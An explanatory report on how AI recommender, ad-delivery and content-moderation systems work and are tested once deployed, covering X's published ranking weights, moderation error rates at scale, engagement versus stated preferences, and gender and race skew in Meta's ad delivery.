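# Testing the safety of AI in recommender systems, ad targeting and content moderation as deployed

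## What are these systems, and what does it mean to test them in use?

Social media platforms and other large online services use AI models for three jobs that together determine what each person sees. A recommender system selects and orders posts, videos or products for each user. An ad delivery system chooses who sees each ad, within the audience the advertiser allowed. Content moderation systems look for posts, accounts and ads that break the platform's rules, then remove them or show them to fewer people. These systems reach a large share of the world's population. Veiga (2026), in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*, reported that Meta's apps (Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger) averaged 3.64 billion daily users in the third quarter of 2026.

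Testing such a system in use means measuring what happens when real people post, scroll, complain and advertise on it. This is broader than checking how often a model gives the right answer on a set of examples, and the two kinds of test can give different results.

### One visit to a feed

Suppose a user opens X, formerly Twitter. X is a convenient example because its engineers published the code behind its "For You" feed in January 2026, according to the marketing trade outlet PPC Land, and X (2026) described a fuller version in May.

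The software fetches the user's recent history and a pool of candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from accounts they don't. For each post, a ranking model estimates the probability that the user will take each of fifteen actions, including liking it, replying to it, sharing it and reporting it to the moderators. Further code combines the fifteen probabilities into one score per post and sorts the posts by score.

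Engagement means the user actions that platforms record, such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time. A furious reply also counts as engagement, and Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, warns in *Recommender systems* (2026) that a recommender may respond to such a reaction by showing the user more of the same. X's formula does, however, subtract points for blocks, mutes and reports, so it treats those actions differently from an angry reply.

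A separate module inserts ads between the posts and tracks sensitive content so that ads do not appear beside it. Classifiers, which are models that sort items into categories such as "spam" or "not spam", have already examined the posts, and a last filter removes spam, violence and gore before they reach the user. Large language models (LLMs), which learn from very large amounts of text and can read, classify and write it, now do much of this work at some companies. *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (heise online, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that LLMs had replaced half of Meta's human review requests.

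A user's exposure is the content they end up seeing, which researchers count in views rather than posts. A rule-breaking video with ten views and another with ten million each add one to a count of bad posts, but the second adds a million times as much exposure. Platforms often publish prevalence, which is the share of all views that go to a given kind of content.

### Model, pipeline and deployed system

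The smallest thing one can test is a single model. Engineers usually begin with offline evaluation, in which they run the model on recorded data, without showing its choices to users, and compare its answers with known ones. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes a similar check. Staff compare a moderation model's decisions with those of the company's most experienced reviewers, and release the model only if it consistently does better than current methods. In early tests, Meta's models for adult sexual solicitation caught more than twice as much violating content as people did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Such figures describe a model's decisions but not how many people see the posts it misses.

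What users see depends on the pipeline, a chain of models and ordinary software that act on each other's results. For example, X's ranking model scores each candidate post independently. Later code lowers the scores of additional posts by the same author, so users don't see posts in exactly the order the model ranked them.

A whole pipeline can perform very differently from what tests of its parts suggest. Suppose 10,000 of a million new posts break a rule. A classifier that catches 90% of those leaves 1,000 up, about 0.1% of the remaining posts. If people argue under these posts, and the ranking model therefore shows each one to five times as many people as an ordinary post, they account for about 0.5% of all views. Exposure to the bad posts is then five times what a count of posts would suggest, even though the classifier still catches 90% of violations, as it did in the laboratory.

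Neumann and Singh, in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, call this kind of compounding a cascade. Their main example is a workplace support chatbot. An employee types that they feel overwhelmed, a database adds their recent messages about deadlines and late nights, a classification service labels the combination a mental health crisis, and the exchange ends with a formal report on file. Each step is defensible on its own. Kennedy, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *Cascade! Human in the loop shortcomings can increase the risk of failures*, describe a similar pattern in recommender systems, where apparently trivial failures build into a serious one, and add that the human overseers can be one of the weak parts. Both papers rely on examples, and neither measures how often cascades happen on a large platform.

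The deployed system also includes the users, creators, advertisers and adversaries, all of whom adapt, so a fixed set of test examples won't contain whatever they try next. Creators who notice that anger draws replies may write angrier posts. The eSafety Commissioner describes a cheap market in fake followers and bots, which inflate likes and comments so that a recommender spreads a post further. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describe a two-tier Iranian influence network, in which invented personas such as fake political scientists wrote the material and "amplifier" accounts spread it. Meta also removed over 159 million scam ads in 2025.

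Events outside the app can also change the results. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) reports that the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.15–0.16% in the last quarter of 2025 to 0.20–0.21% in the second quarter of 2026, which the company attributed to real-world events. Changes in how content is measured can have a similar effect. The prevalence of adult nudity on Instagram appeared to increase in late 2025, and Meta attributed this to new training and procedures for reviewers, which changed how they labelled the samples used to estimate prevalence.

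The standard tool for testing at this level is the A/B test, a live experiment that gives randomly chosen users a changed system and compares them with the rest. Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024) reviewed 144 articles in *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours*, and write that controlled experiments are attractive mainly because they can separate cause from coincidence. Platforms run A/B tests routinely, but outside researchers seldom can, because they need access to the platform's users and its recommender.

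A dispute in November 2026 shows why it helps to say which of these things a test has examined. Meta employees told the Guardian that the company's AI moderation misses nuance, particularly outside English, that it wrongly removes posts, and that some of the human teams behind it have shrunk to two-thirds or half their former size. Meta replied that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans and found 10% more violations (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Both accounts can be true, because an average can improve while results in some languages get worse, and a test of decisions does not measure how long users wait for someone to reverse a wrong one. The employees' evidence is anecdotal, but it concerns the deployed system, and Meta's percentages do not refute it.

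### Small error rates at large scale

Suppose a moderation system makes one billion decisions a day and is right 99.99% of the time. It still makes 100,000 errors a day, or 36.5 million a year. A tester who tried it on 1,000 random examples would find no errors about nine times in ten.

Real figures are of this order. The South African news site IT-Online reported that TikTok removed 184 million videos in the first quarter of 2026, about 0.5% of all uploads, and that automated tools took down 178 million of them. TikTok restored 8.8 million videos after further review, an average of about 98,000 a day. That count excludes mistakes that nobody noticed or that TikTok did not concede.

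The same errors can look negligible or worrying, depending on the denominator. Meta states that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content that people produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. If the total were 200 billion (an illustrative number, since Meta gives no exact one), that would mean fewer than 200 million wrongful removals in three months, or fewer than about 2.2 million a day. Meta also reports that about 91% of its removals on Facebook and 92% on Instagram were correct at the end of June 2026, so roughly one removal in eleven or twelve was a mistake. Both statements can be true because Meta removes very little of what people post, under 1% in the third quarter of 2025 according to its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025).

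The share of decisions reversed on appeal is higher still. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law that makes very large platforms assess, reduce and report the risks their services create, users can challenge moderation decisions. The European Commission counted 165 million appealed decisions in *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), and platforms reversed 30% of them. People appeal when they think they have a case, so this figure doesn't estimate the error rate across all decisions. All of these numbers concern over-enforcement, which is action against content that breaks no rule, and don't measure under-enforcement, which is rule-breaking content that stays up.

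Repeated decisions also increase the risk to individuals. At an error rate of 1 in 10,000, a person who posts three times a day has about a 10% chance of at least one wrongful removal within a year, if errors are random. Errors rarely are. Meta disclosed that a software bug more than doubled its false positives for a brief period in late 2025. Errors also cluster by language and topic. If 1% of the billion daily decisions concerned posts in one language and all 100,000 errors fell there, speakers of that language would face an error rate of 1 in 100, even though the overall rate would still be 1 in 10,000.

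### Who bears the harm

Some harms affect a single user and are clear from a single decision. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that Meta's systems were deleting Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake, and that often the only way to appeal was through more AI. An investigator can judge such a case from the account, the rule and the ban.

Other harms to one user build up over weeks. The eSafety Commissioner uses the term "cumulative harm" for repeated negative effects that may each be harmless alone. Its paper gives the example of people who engage with posts about recovery from an eating disorder and then receive posts that document someone's relapse. Some users find such posts helpful, but they harm others, so a reviewer could not tell from a single post how it affected a particular user. Testers would need a record of what that user saw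 over time and some account of how they were doing.

Harm to a group can be detected only by comparing it with other groups. Kennedy and colleagues cite a human rights review of Meta's work in Israel and Palestine, which found that the company's systems proactively detected potentially violating posts in Arabic at significantly higher rates than in Hebrew. The likely reason was that Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew. Even if every removal of an Arabic post had been correct under the rules, the treatment would still have been unequal. Similarly, nobody can tell from one man's screen whether a job ad also reached women. Harm to an age group is harder to prove. Veiga reported that Meta reached an $18 billion settlement with 48 US states in August 2026 over the effects of social media on teenagers' mental health, but neither a settlement nor any single post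 can establish that social media caused those effects.

A service's mistakes can also harm people who never used it. Between November 2025 and January 2026, Meta removed over 344,000 ads for "nudify" apps, which make fake nude or sexual images of people without their consent. A reviewer can recognize such an ad on sight, but the person in the image may have no account, and an A/B test that compares two groups of users would then miss the harm. Pappalardo and colleagues, whose survey covers navigation apps as well as feeds, list higher carbon dioxide emissions, which affect everyone, among the unintended effects of recommenders.

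A single decision can harm public life if its target is prominent enough. In the autumn of 2026, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's campaign in Brazil, the US protest coalition No Kings and a Senate candidate in Florida all faced restrictions on Meta's platforms, and each time Meta blamed errors in its systems (Wallace 2026, *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings*). More often, any harm comes from many decisions combined. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues) points out that one AI-generated comment or recommendation may be harmless, while millions of them crowd out other voices and distort what institutions take to be public demand. Similarly, Pappalardo and colleagues class polarization and inequality as systemic outcomes because they are properties of a population, which a tester will not find in a single post or one person's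 feed.

Neumann and Singh call for audits of whole systems to complement tests of models, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ask for much the same. The eSafety Commissioner examines how the overall design of a recommender affects users, beyond particular types of content. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Oversight Board asks Meta to gather more data on its new moderation models, publish what it finds and accept independent oversight during the change. Model tests are still worth keeping because they cost little to run, engineers can repeat them, and they can catch a bad classifier before it acts on anyone's posts.

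## How does an AI model choose what appears in a feed?

Each time someone opens the "For You" feed on X, the software narrows millions of posts to about 35. Methods that need little computation discard nearly all of them, and a large model then evaluates the remaining few thousand. YouTube, TikTok, Instagram and Facebook keep their ranking code private, so X offers an unusually detailed view of how a large recommender works.

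X's first code release of 2026 left out the ranking weights, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) pointed out. These weights set how much each predicted action adds to or subtracts from a post's score. Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that X published the weights on 13 August, along with the code it uses to train and run its ranking model.

### From millions of posts to a few thousand

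Suppose the software is assembling a user's feed, and someone the user doesn't follow has written an angry post about a new bus lane. The software fetches the user's history and then gathers candidate posts. A store called Thunder supplies recent posts from accounts the user follows, and a system called Phoenix searches the rest of the platform, which is how the bus lane post can reach the user.

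X describes the search as a two-tower model. The towers are two neural networks, one that turns the user's details and history into a list of numbers and another that does the same for each post. The software multiplies the numbers in the same position in the two lists, adds up the results, and keeps the posts with the highest totals. If each list had only two numbers, a user with (0.9, 0.1) and a post with (0.8, 0.2) would score 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, while the same user and a post with (0.1, 0.9) would score 0.18. Real lists are much longer, and even the small demonstration model that X released in May uses 256 numbers.

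The search is fast but crude. If it misses a post that would have scored well, the ranking model never receives that post, so testing the ranking model alone would not reveal the loss.

Filters then remove duplicates, posts the user has already seen, posts by accounts they have blocked or muted, posts containing muted words, and posts that are too old. Antipov gives the age limit as 48 hours, but *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the August code, found that the limit varies with where the post came from.

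### Many predictions, one score

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind LLMs, predicts how the user will respond to each remaining post. X adapted the model from Grok-1, a language model released by xAI, to make these predictions instead of writing text. In May it estimated the probabilities of fifteen actions, of which eleven were positive and four were negative: choosing "not interested", blocking, muting and reporting. By August it made about sixty predictions, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, including how many seconds the user would spend looking at the post.

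Ordinary code then combines the predictions:

Score = Σ weight × P(action)

P(action) is the predicted probability of an action, and Σ means adding up the results for all the actions.

An example with three actions and invented numbers shows how much the weights matter. Post A is a friend's holiday photo and post B is the bus lane complaint.

| | P(like) | P(reply) | P(report) |
|---|---|---|---|
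| Post A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Post B | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.004 |

Suppose a like has a weight of 1, a reply 10 and a report −50:

- Post A: 0.10 × 1 + 0.01 × 10 − 0.001 × 50 = 0.15
- Post B: 0.04 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 − 0.004 × 50 = 0.34

With a reply weight of 10, the complaint goes first. If the weight falls to 1, the photo (post A) scores 0.06 and the complaint (post B) scores −0.11, so the photo goes first. The posts and the model's predictions are the same in both cases, so a test of the model's accuracy would give the same results even though the user would see a different post at the top.

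Antipov lists the main weights that X published in August:

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copy the link to share it | 20 |
| Reply, quote, or send by direct message | 5 |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Open the post | 0.4 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
| Choose "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 |

Each weight in X's formula multiplies the probability that one particular viewer will act, not the number of likes or reports a post has already received. X's developers added a note to the code the next day to explain this, because some readers had divided the report weight (234) by the like weight (0.5) and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. The developers also wrote that a report is, on average, over a thousand times less likely than a like. On those averages, the report term subtracts less than half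 of what the like term adds (468 / 1,000 = 0.468).

The invented report probabilities above are therefore too high for X. If they were twenty times lower, the published weights would give post A a score of about 0.09 and post B about 0.22. The complaint would still rank first, almost entirely because of its predicted replies.

Replies counted for even more in the formula that Twitter released in 2023. Messing (2023), in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, noted that a like was worth half a retweet and a reply was worth 27 retweets. A reply was therefore worth 54 likes, compared with ten in August 2026. The comparison is rough because the weights apply to predictions from different models.

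X's engineers recently used these numbers to deal with a problem in the live feed. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said that the reply prediction had been the largest contributor to "ragebait", posts that provoke people into responding. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes him as saying that X gave the prediction a "15x boost" for friends' posts, and that this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. The change appears smaller in the code. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, X adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5 when two users follow each other, which makes it four times as large. The drop in ragebait cannot be confirmed from the code, which contains no record of what users saw.

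Published weights may soon be out of date. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* noted that platforms adjust them often, and that Twitter had already changed its 2023 file once since releasing it. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reported that Musk announced two changes on 20 October 2026 that would make the feed rely less on likes, reposts and replies.

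Publication can change what people post. Within about a week of the August release, Social Media Today advised brands that the best way to reach more people on X was to write posts users would share.

### What happens after the sum

The system then makes several adjustments so that one busy author or one subject doesn't fill the feed. An author's highest-scoring post keeps its full score, the next keeps 62.5%, the third keeps 43.75%, and so on towards a minimum of 25%. These figures fit the formula 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ᵏ, where k is the number of posts by the same author that rank higher.

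The ranking system cuts a post's score by 25% unless it is an original post (not a reply or repost) by an account the user follows. With the published weights and the lower report probabilities, this cut lowers the bus lane complaint's score from 0.22 to about 0.17, still above the friend's photo at 0.09. If the complaint were its author's third post in the list, its score would drop to about 0.07, below the photo's.

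X also makes room for little-known authors. If fewer than 1,000 people have seen a post and its author has fewer than 1,000 followers, the software can lift it to around the fifteenth or sixteenth place in the feed. It can do this for one post. Another step separates posts that closely resemble each other.

The software selects 50 posts but shows about 35, because a final visibility filter removes some. The filter applies stricter rules to posts from authors the user doesn't follow. Following an author removes 26 of the checks, so a post labelled as likely spam may reach only the author's followers. The module that inserts ads can then change the order again.

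An outsider cannot work out why a given post reached a given person from the code and weights alone. Messing argued in 2023 that researchers would need the model's inputs, internal parameters and data as well as the code, and would still have to test the running system because it behaves differently for each user. X's newer release includes training code, but with synthetic data and scaled-down settings for outsiders to experiment with.

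The move to a single large model has made the code less informative in one respect. In the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, Gregor Wiedemann, a computational social scientist at the institute, wrote that the January version was less transparent than it might seem. He noted that earlier versions openly revealed a preference for Musk's posts, whereas a transformer now controls the selection. If the model learned from users' behaviour to favour one author, that preference would appear only in its output, not as a written rule in the code.

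### Why each post gets its score alone

Transformers normally let every part of the input influence how the model processes the other parts. X's transformer, however, can relate each candidate post only to the user's history and not to the other candidates, a design that X calls candidate isolation.

This gives a post the same score whatever else is in the batch. It also saves computing. X stores up to 750 scored posts for three minutes, and if the user refreshes the feed in that time, the software can reuse the scores without running the model again.

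The drawback of scoring each post separately is that the score cannot reflect how a run of similar posts affects a reader. If ten posts about losing weight are among the candidates, each gets the score it would have got alone, so the scores don't account for the "cumulative harm" that the eSafety Commissioner describes.

X's later steps help a little. One of them separates similar posts by balancing their scores against their resemblance to each other, with a setting of 0.65 on a scale where 1 would mean that only the score counts. But this step measures only how alike the posts are, not whether the repetition hurts anyone, so it might treat ten differently worded posts as varied even if they all make a reader anxious about their body.

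The user's history carries some information from one visit to the next. If a user got bored and chose "not interested", the model can lower its predictions for similar posts. But if they stopped to read each post because it worried them, the history shows long viewing times, much as it would if they had enjoyed the posts. None of the fifteen actions that X listed in May measures how a person feels a week later.

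### Recommenders that generate their choices

X's transformer scores posts that another part of the system has found. A generative recommender instead produces the choices itself, much as an LLM produces words. *RecoGEM* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the software that runs such models at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company.

Every item in the catalogue has an identifier made of a few symbols. Early symbols stand for broad groups of items and later ones for narrower groups. The model uses a user's history to predict the first symbol, then the second, and so on until the identifier is complete. In the paper's example, this is like choosing "smartphone" first and ending with a particular iPhone. At each step the software keeps the most promising partial identifiers and drops the rest, a method called beam search. The completed identifiers lead to the items the user sees.

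A generative model is attractive because it can do the work of several models. In an older pipeline, an early stage that uses little compute may discard the item that would have suited the user best, as X's two-tower search can. A generative model uses its full capacity from the first step, but if it drops a partial identifier, it loses every item whose identifier begins that way.

Companies already use these systems in their products. Kuaishou's software had been running for over nine months when the paper appeared. It served search, advertising and recommendation in apps with an average of 400 million daily users, supported more than ten families of models, and handled up to 60,000 requests a second. Yang and colleagues also cite deployments at Google and Meta, but don't say how much of those companies' traffic generative models handle.

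Generative recommenders may be harder for outsiders to examine. X's formula keeps its weights separate from its predictions, so a reader can see that a reply counts ten times as much as a like. Kuaishou's researchers see an advantage in a generative model's ability to optimize different signals together, but the balance between those signals may then be set during training, where outsiders can't see it.

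The systems also change quickly. At the busiest time, updates to model parameters across Kuaishou's servers reached 107 a minute, and the company has used about twenty variants of the rules for keeping or dropping partial identifiers. A tester would need to record which version produced a result, because that version might be gone the same day.

### What people engage with and what they say they want

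A recommender learns mainly from what people do, whether it scores posts or generates identifiers. Researchers call preferences inferred from behaviour "revealed preferences" and those people report when asked "stated preferences". The two don't always match, so a feed that maximizes engagement may not be the feed its users want.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested this on Twitter (now X) in February 2023. They recruited 806 users in the United States to install a browser extension, which collected the first ten tweets that the engagement-based ranking would have shown each person and hid them during collection. The researchers also fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They needed this second set because people who follow angry accounts can see angry tweets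 even without engagement-based ranking.

Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. They reported what emotions the author expressed, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The table shows the difference in ratings between the engagement-based and chronological feeds, measured in standard deviations, which describe how widely the ratings vary.

| Outcome | Difference |
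|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader, all tweets | +0.12 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

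If the ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would mean the average tweet in the engagement-based feed expressed more anger than about 68% of those in the chronological feed.

Overall, people in the study liked the tweets in the engagement-based feed very slightly more than those in the chronological feed, and the engagement-based feed made them a little happier as well as angrier. But the political tweets it chose were ones people said they wanted less than those they would have seen in chronological order. Twitter's own A/B tests had found that the engagement-based feed kept people on the platform longer, so measuring only time spent would have made the ranking look like an improvement without revealing that people wanted its political tweets less.

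The study is limited because it captured one moment, had people rate tweets one at a time instead of scrolling, and drew participants who were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. X has since replaced the ranking system the study examined. Milli and colleagues also note that a comparison at one moment misses how a ranking can change what people write and whom they follow, which would alter the chronological feed too.

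Later work on X suggests that replies are a source of the gap. Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and colleagues collected the feeds of 715 American users in September and October 2024, and scored the posts against 19 personal values that each user had ranked in a survey. Posts at odds with a user's values were more likely to move into the "For You" feed than posts that matched them, according to Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026). Users mostly liked and reposted agreeable content. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, but people often used them to argue. 404 Media quotes Epstein as saying that the ranking seems to learn more from replies, even though they are rarer.

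That study was observational, so it can't establish that replies caused the mismatch. The pattern was stronger among Democrats, and Epstein said he did not know why. One possibility is that X had more right-wing content for them to disagree with.

Another experiment let users choose the values they wanted their feeds to favour. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) found that the order of posts in these feeds did not correlate with their order in the engagement-based feeds.

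### Why asking people doesn't settle it

What people say they want is also imperfect evidence. They may give the answer that sounds respectable, and someone who asks for serious news may be happy watching dog videos after work. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) tried to reduce this problem by asking 20 Americans aged 18 to 24 to build a news feed for an invented person instead of themselves. The participants chose more reliable sources than a feed designed for engagement would have, and judged the result more satisfying. But the study deliberately excluded people whose behaviour matched their stated preferences, so it can't show how common a gap between the two is. Participants also might not keep reading a feed they had built for someone else.

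Ranking by stated preference can leave people seeing less from their political opponents. Milli and colleagues built a new feed for each person from the ten tweets they most wanted to see, out of roughly twenty they had rated. These tweets were less angry and less partisan than those in the engagement-based feed, but almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other political side. The new feed contained less hostility towards the reader's own side and about as much towards the other side.

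A small change to the method avoided much of this. When two tweets tied on stated preference, the researchers picked the less hostile one, and the resulting feed contained far less hostile content without showing people more of their own side. They had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them selected for engagement, so a platform with millions of posts might get different results. Epstein, whose team built a browser extension that re-ranks feeds by users' stated values, also warned of "value echo chambers".

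Platforms already collect some signals that are closer to stated preferences. One is the "not interested" button, which X gives a large negative weight. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, X also reserves the twelfth place in the feed for an occasional survey, though this alone does not show that the answers affect the ranking. The main obstacle to using such signals is that they are scarce. Milli and colleagues write that engagement remains the main target for ranking because platforms rarely observe what users say they want. Kim and colleagues add that nobody can ask users about every post, that rating posts one by one is tiring, and that answers about a few posts are hard to generalize.

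Some researchers propose training models to predict how people would answer survey questions. In a system like X's, the formula could include the predicted answer as one more probability, but the platform would still have to choose its weight. If that weight were close to zero, the survey would have almost no effect on what anyone saw.

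## How does an AI model decide who sees an advertisement?

Ads appear among the posts in a feed, but they are selected separately, based on money as well as predicted behaviour. The advertiser and the platform both decide who sees an ad. The advertiser first picks an audience, such as adults in Ohio or the people on a customer list. This is called targeting. The platform then decides which members of that audience see the ad, which is called ad delivery. If the audience contains ten million people and the budget pays for ten thousand views, the platform does most of the selecting.

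Public concern at first centred on targeting. *Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2019) recounts how ProPublica journalists placed housing ads on Facebook in 2016 that excluded people with particular "ethnic affinities". Facebook later agreed, in a lawsuit settlement, to stop advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit ads by age or gender. The DSA now bars platforms from using sensitive data, such as religion, to profile people for ads. But a ban on targeting by gender does not determine which users the platform shows a job ad to when the advertiser targets everyone.

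### Retrieval, prediction and auction

When an ad slot opens, the platform retrieves and ranks candidates much as it does with posts, except that only ads whose audience includes the user can compete. Meta says it does this for thousands of ads within milliseconds. To work that fast, it uses a large model to summarize each user's history in advance as a list of numbers. That history can run to thousands of clicks, views and purchases. A lighter model later combines the summary with the user's latest actions and the details of each candidate ad.

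The result is an estimated action rate, the probability that this user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click or buy. The ads then compete in an auction. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give Meta's formula:

Total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

If an advertiser bids $10 for a purchase and the model predicts a 2% chance of one, the first part of the ad's total is $10 × 0.02, or $0.20. The quality score is an estimate of how good the ad's text and pictures are. The ad with the highest total usually gets the slot, although platforms sometimes skip an advertiser who has just reached the same user, and they spread each budget over the campaign.

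Most advertisers set a budget and let Meta's software bid for each person. Meta's models therefore control every term in the formula, and the advertiser sees none of the values.

### GEM and generative ad systems

Meta's predictions now draw on its Generative Ads Recommendation Model (GEM). Despite its name, GEM predicts how people will respond to ads and does not write them. It learns from how users interact with both ads and ordinary posts. By August 2026, it had trillions of parameters in lookup tables and billions more in its neural network, and Meta had quadrupled its training computation within twelve months.

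GEM is so large that running it for every ad slot would take too long, so Meta uses it to train hundreds of smaller models that run in its apps. The main technique is distillation, in which a small model learns to reproduce both a large model's predictions and the recorded outcomes. GEM's predictions can be out of date by the time a smaller model learns from them, so an extra component corrects them using the most recent clicks and purchases. The smaller models also reuse some of GEM's parameters and its numerical summaries of users and ads.

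Meta reported that GEM raised ad conversions (purchases or other actions that advertisers want) by 5% on Instagram and 3% on Facebook's feed in the second quarter of 2025. A later post reported cumulative gains of 6% and 3% from GEM's newer model for user histories together with other improvements. It also reported 3.5% more ad clicks on Facebook. These figures do not show whether the extra conversions came evenly from different groups of people. A bias in GEM could reach hundreds of models at once, so someone who found it in one would need to check the others.

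Kuaishou, the Chinese video company, uses a generative recommender for its ads, described in *Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising* (Xue, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The model first learns from users' recorded behaviour, with more weight on purchases than on clicks and more weight on users who are worth more to advertisers. Further training rewards it for ranking the ads with the highest expected revenue first. In live A/B tests, the system raised ad revenue by up to 4.2%. The company also reports that small and medium-sized advertisers got 17.5% more delivery.

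In *Towards Reliable, Scalable, and Value-Aligned Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising*, Kuaishou's engineers later compared the ten ads that would earn the most with the ten to which their model gave the highest probability for the same user (Xiao, Sheng and colleagues, 2026). On average, the two lists shared only about 2% of their ads. The engineers then built expected revenue into each stage of the model's work, which the paper calls "value alignment", meaning alignment with commercial value. The overlap rose to about 30%. Together with other improvements, this change raised revenue by 3.07%.

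### Skew without discriminatory targeting

Suppose an employer advertises a job to all adults and bids $10 for each application. The model predicts that 2% of men and 1% of women who see the ad will apply. The strongest rival ad is worth $0.15 for every user, and the quality scores are zero.

| | Man's slot | Woman's slot |
|---|---|---|
| Job ad | $10 × 0.02 = $0.20 | $10 × 0.01 = $0.10 |
| Rival ad | $0.15 | $0.15 |
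| Winner | Job ad | Rival ad |

Only men see the job ad, and all of them do, even though the women include half as many likely applicants as the men. This happens without the employer excluding anybody, and the predictions may be perfectly accurate. Any bid between $7.50 and $15 would have the same result, while a higher bid would reach both groups and a lower one would reach neither. In practice, rival ads differ from slot to slot, so the skew is usually partial.

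The job ad can also end up going only to men when the model predicts no difference between men and women. Suppose everyone has a 1.5% chance of applying, so the job ad is worth $0.15 in every slot. If other advertisers compete harder for women, and the best rival ad is worth $0.20 for a woman and $0.10 for a man, only men see the job ad. *Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) cites a study by Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker in which ads for science and technology careers, meant to be gender-neutral, went disproportionately to men because women cost more to reach.

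### The first delivery experiments

Researchers had long suspected that ad delivery could skew an audience, but Ali and colleagues were the first to isolate the platform's role. They bought hundreds of ads on Facebook, aimed different ads at the same audience, and compared who saw them. Facebook reported viewers' gender and location but not their race, so the researchers built audiences in which a viewer's location indicated their race. The ads cost a little over $8,500.

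In the most extreme cases, ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, ads for supermarket cashiers reached an audience that was 85% women, and ads for taxi jobs reached an audience that was 75% Black. Some housing ads reached audiences that were over 72% Black, while others with the same targeting and budget reached audiences that were about 51% Black.

Budget affected the proportion of men who saw an ad, even when the ads were identical. The audience was over 55% men for ads with very low budgets and under 45% men for ads with high budgets, as one would expect if it cost more to show ads to women.

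An ad's picture also affected who saw it, and one test showed that this skew did not depend on viewers' reactions. The researchers made stereotypically male and female images more than 98% transparent, so that people saw a white square but software could still read the picture. Facebook still delivered the ads differently, probably because it had automatically classified the images and predicted who would be interested before anyone could click.

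These results come from the researchers' own ads, mostly on subjects such as music and bodybuilding, so they can't show how much skew was typical of job or housing ads. Later audits, which Corpus and Koenecke review, found similar patterns elsewhere. Ads for software engineering jobs went more to men, ads for predatory colleges went more to Black users, and a California campaign for a food benefit reached too few Spanish speakers.

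### The US housing settlement

In June 2022 Meta settled a US government case over discrimination in housing ads. It paid $115,054, the maximum civil penalty under the Fair Housing Act, and agreed to build a system to reduce differences in ad delivery, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*. The agreement described in the department's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* provided for court oversight through 27 June 2026. Meta launched the system, called the Variance Reduction System (VRS), for housing ads in 2023 and later voluntarily extended it to job and credit ads.

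VRS compares two proportions for each group. The eligible ratio is the group's share of all ad views over the past 30 days among users who fit the ad's audience. The delivery ratio is its share of the views of this particular ad. The difference between them gives the variance:

Variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

If men and women each account for half of the eligible views, but 40% of the ad's views go to men and 60% to women, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, or 10%. Moving a tenth of the ad's views from women to men would remove it. Meta takes gender from users' profiles and estimates race from surnames and postal areas.

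While the ad runs, VRS repeatedly measures the variance and applies a multiplier to raise or lower the bid. The model that chooses whether to raise or lower it receives a numerical summary of the viewer, without a label for race or gender. In the job example, either of two changes would close the gap between the groups. A multiplier of 1.6 in women's slots would raise the ad's value there from $0.10 to $0.16, enough to beat the rival, so women would see the job too. A multiplier of 0.7 in men's slots would lower the ad's value there from $0.20 to $0.14, and then nobody would see the job.

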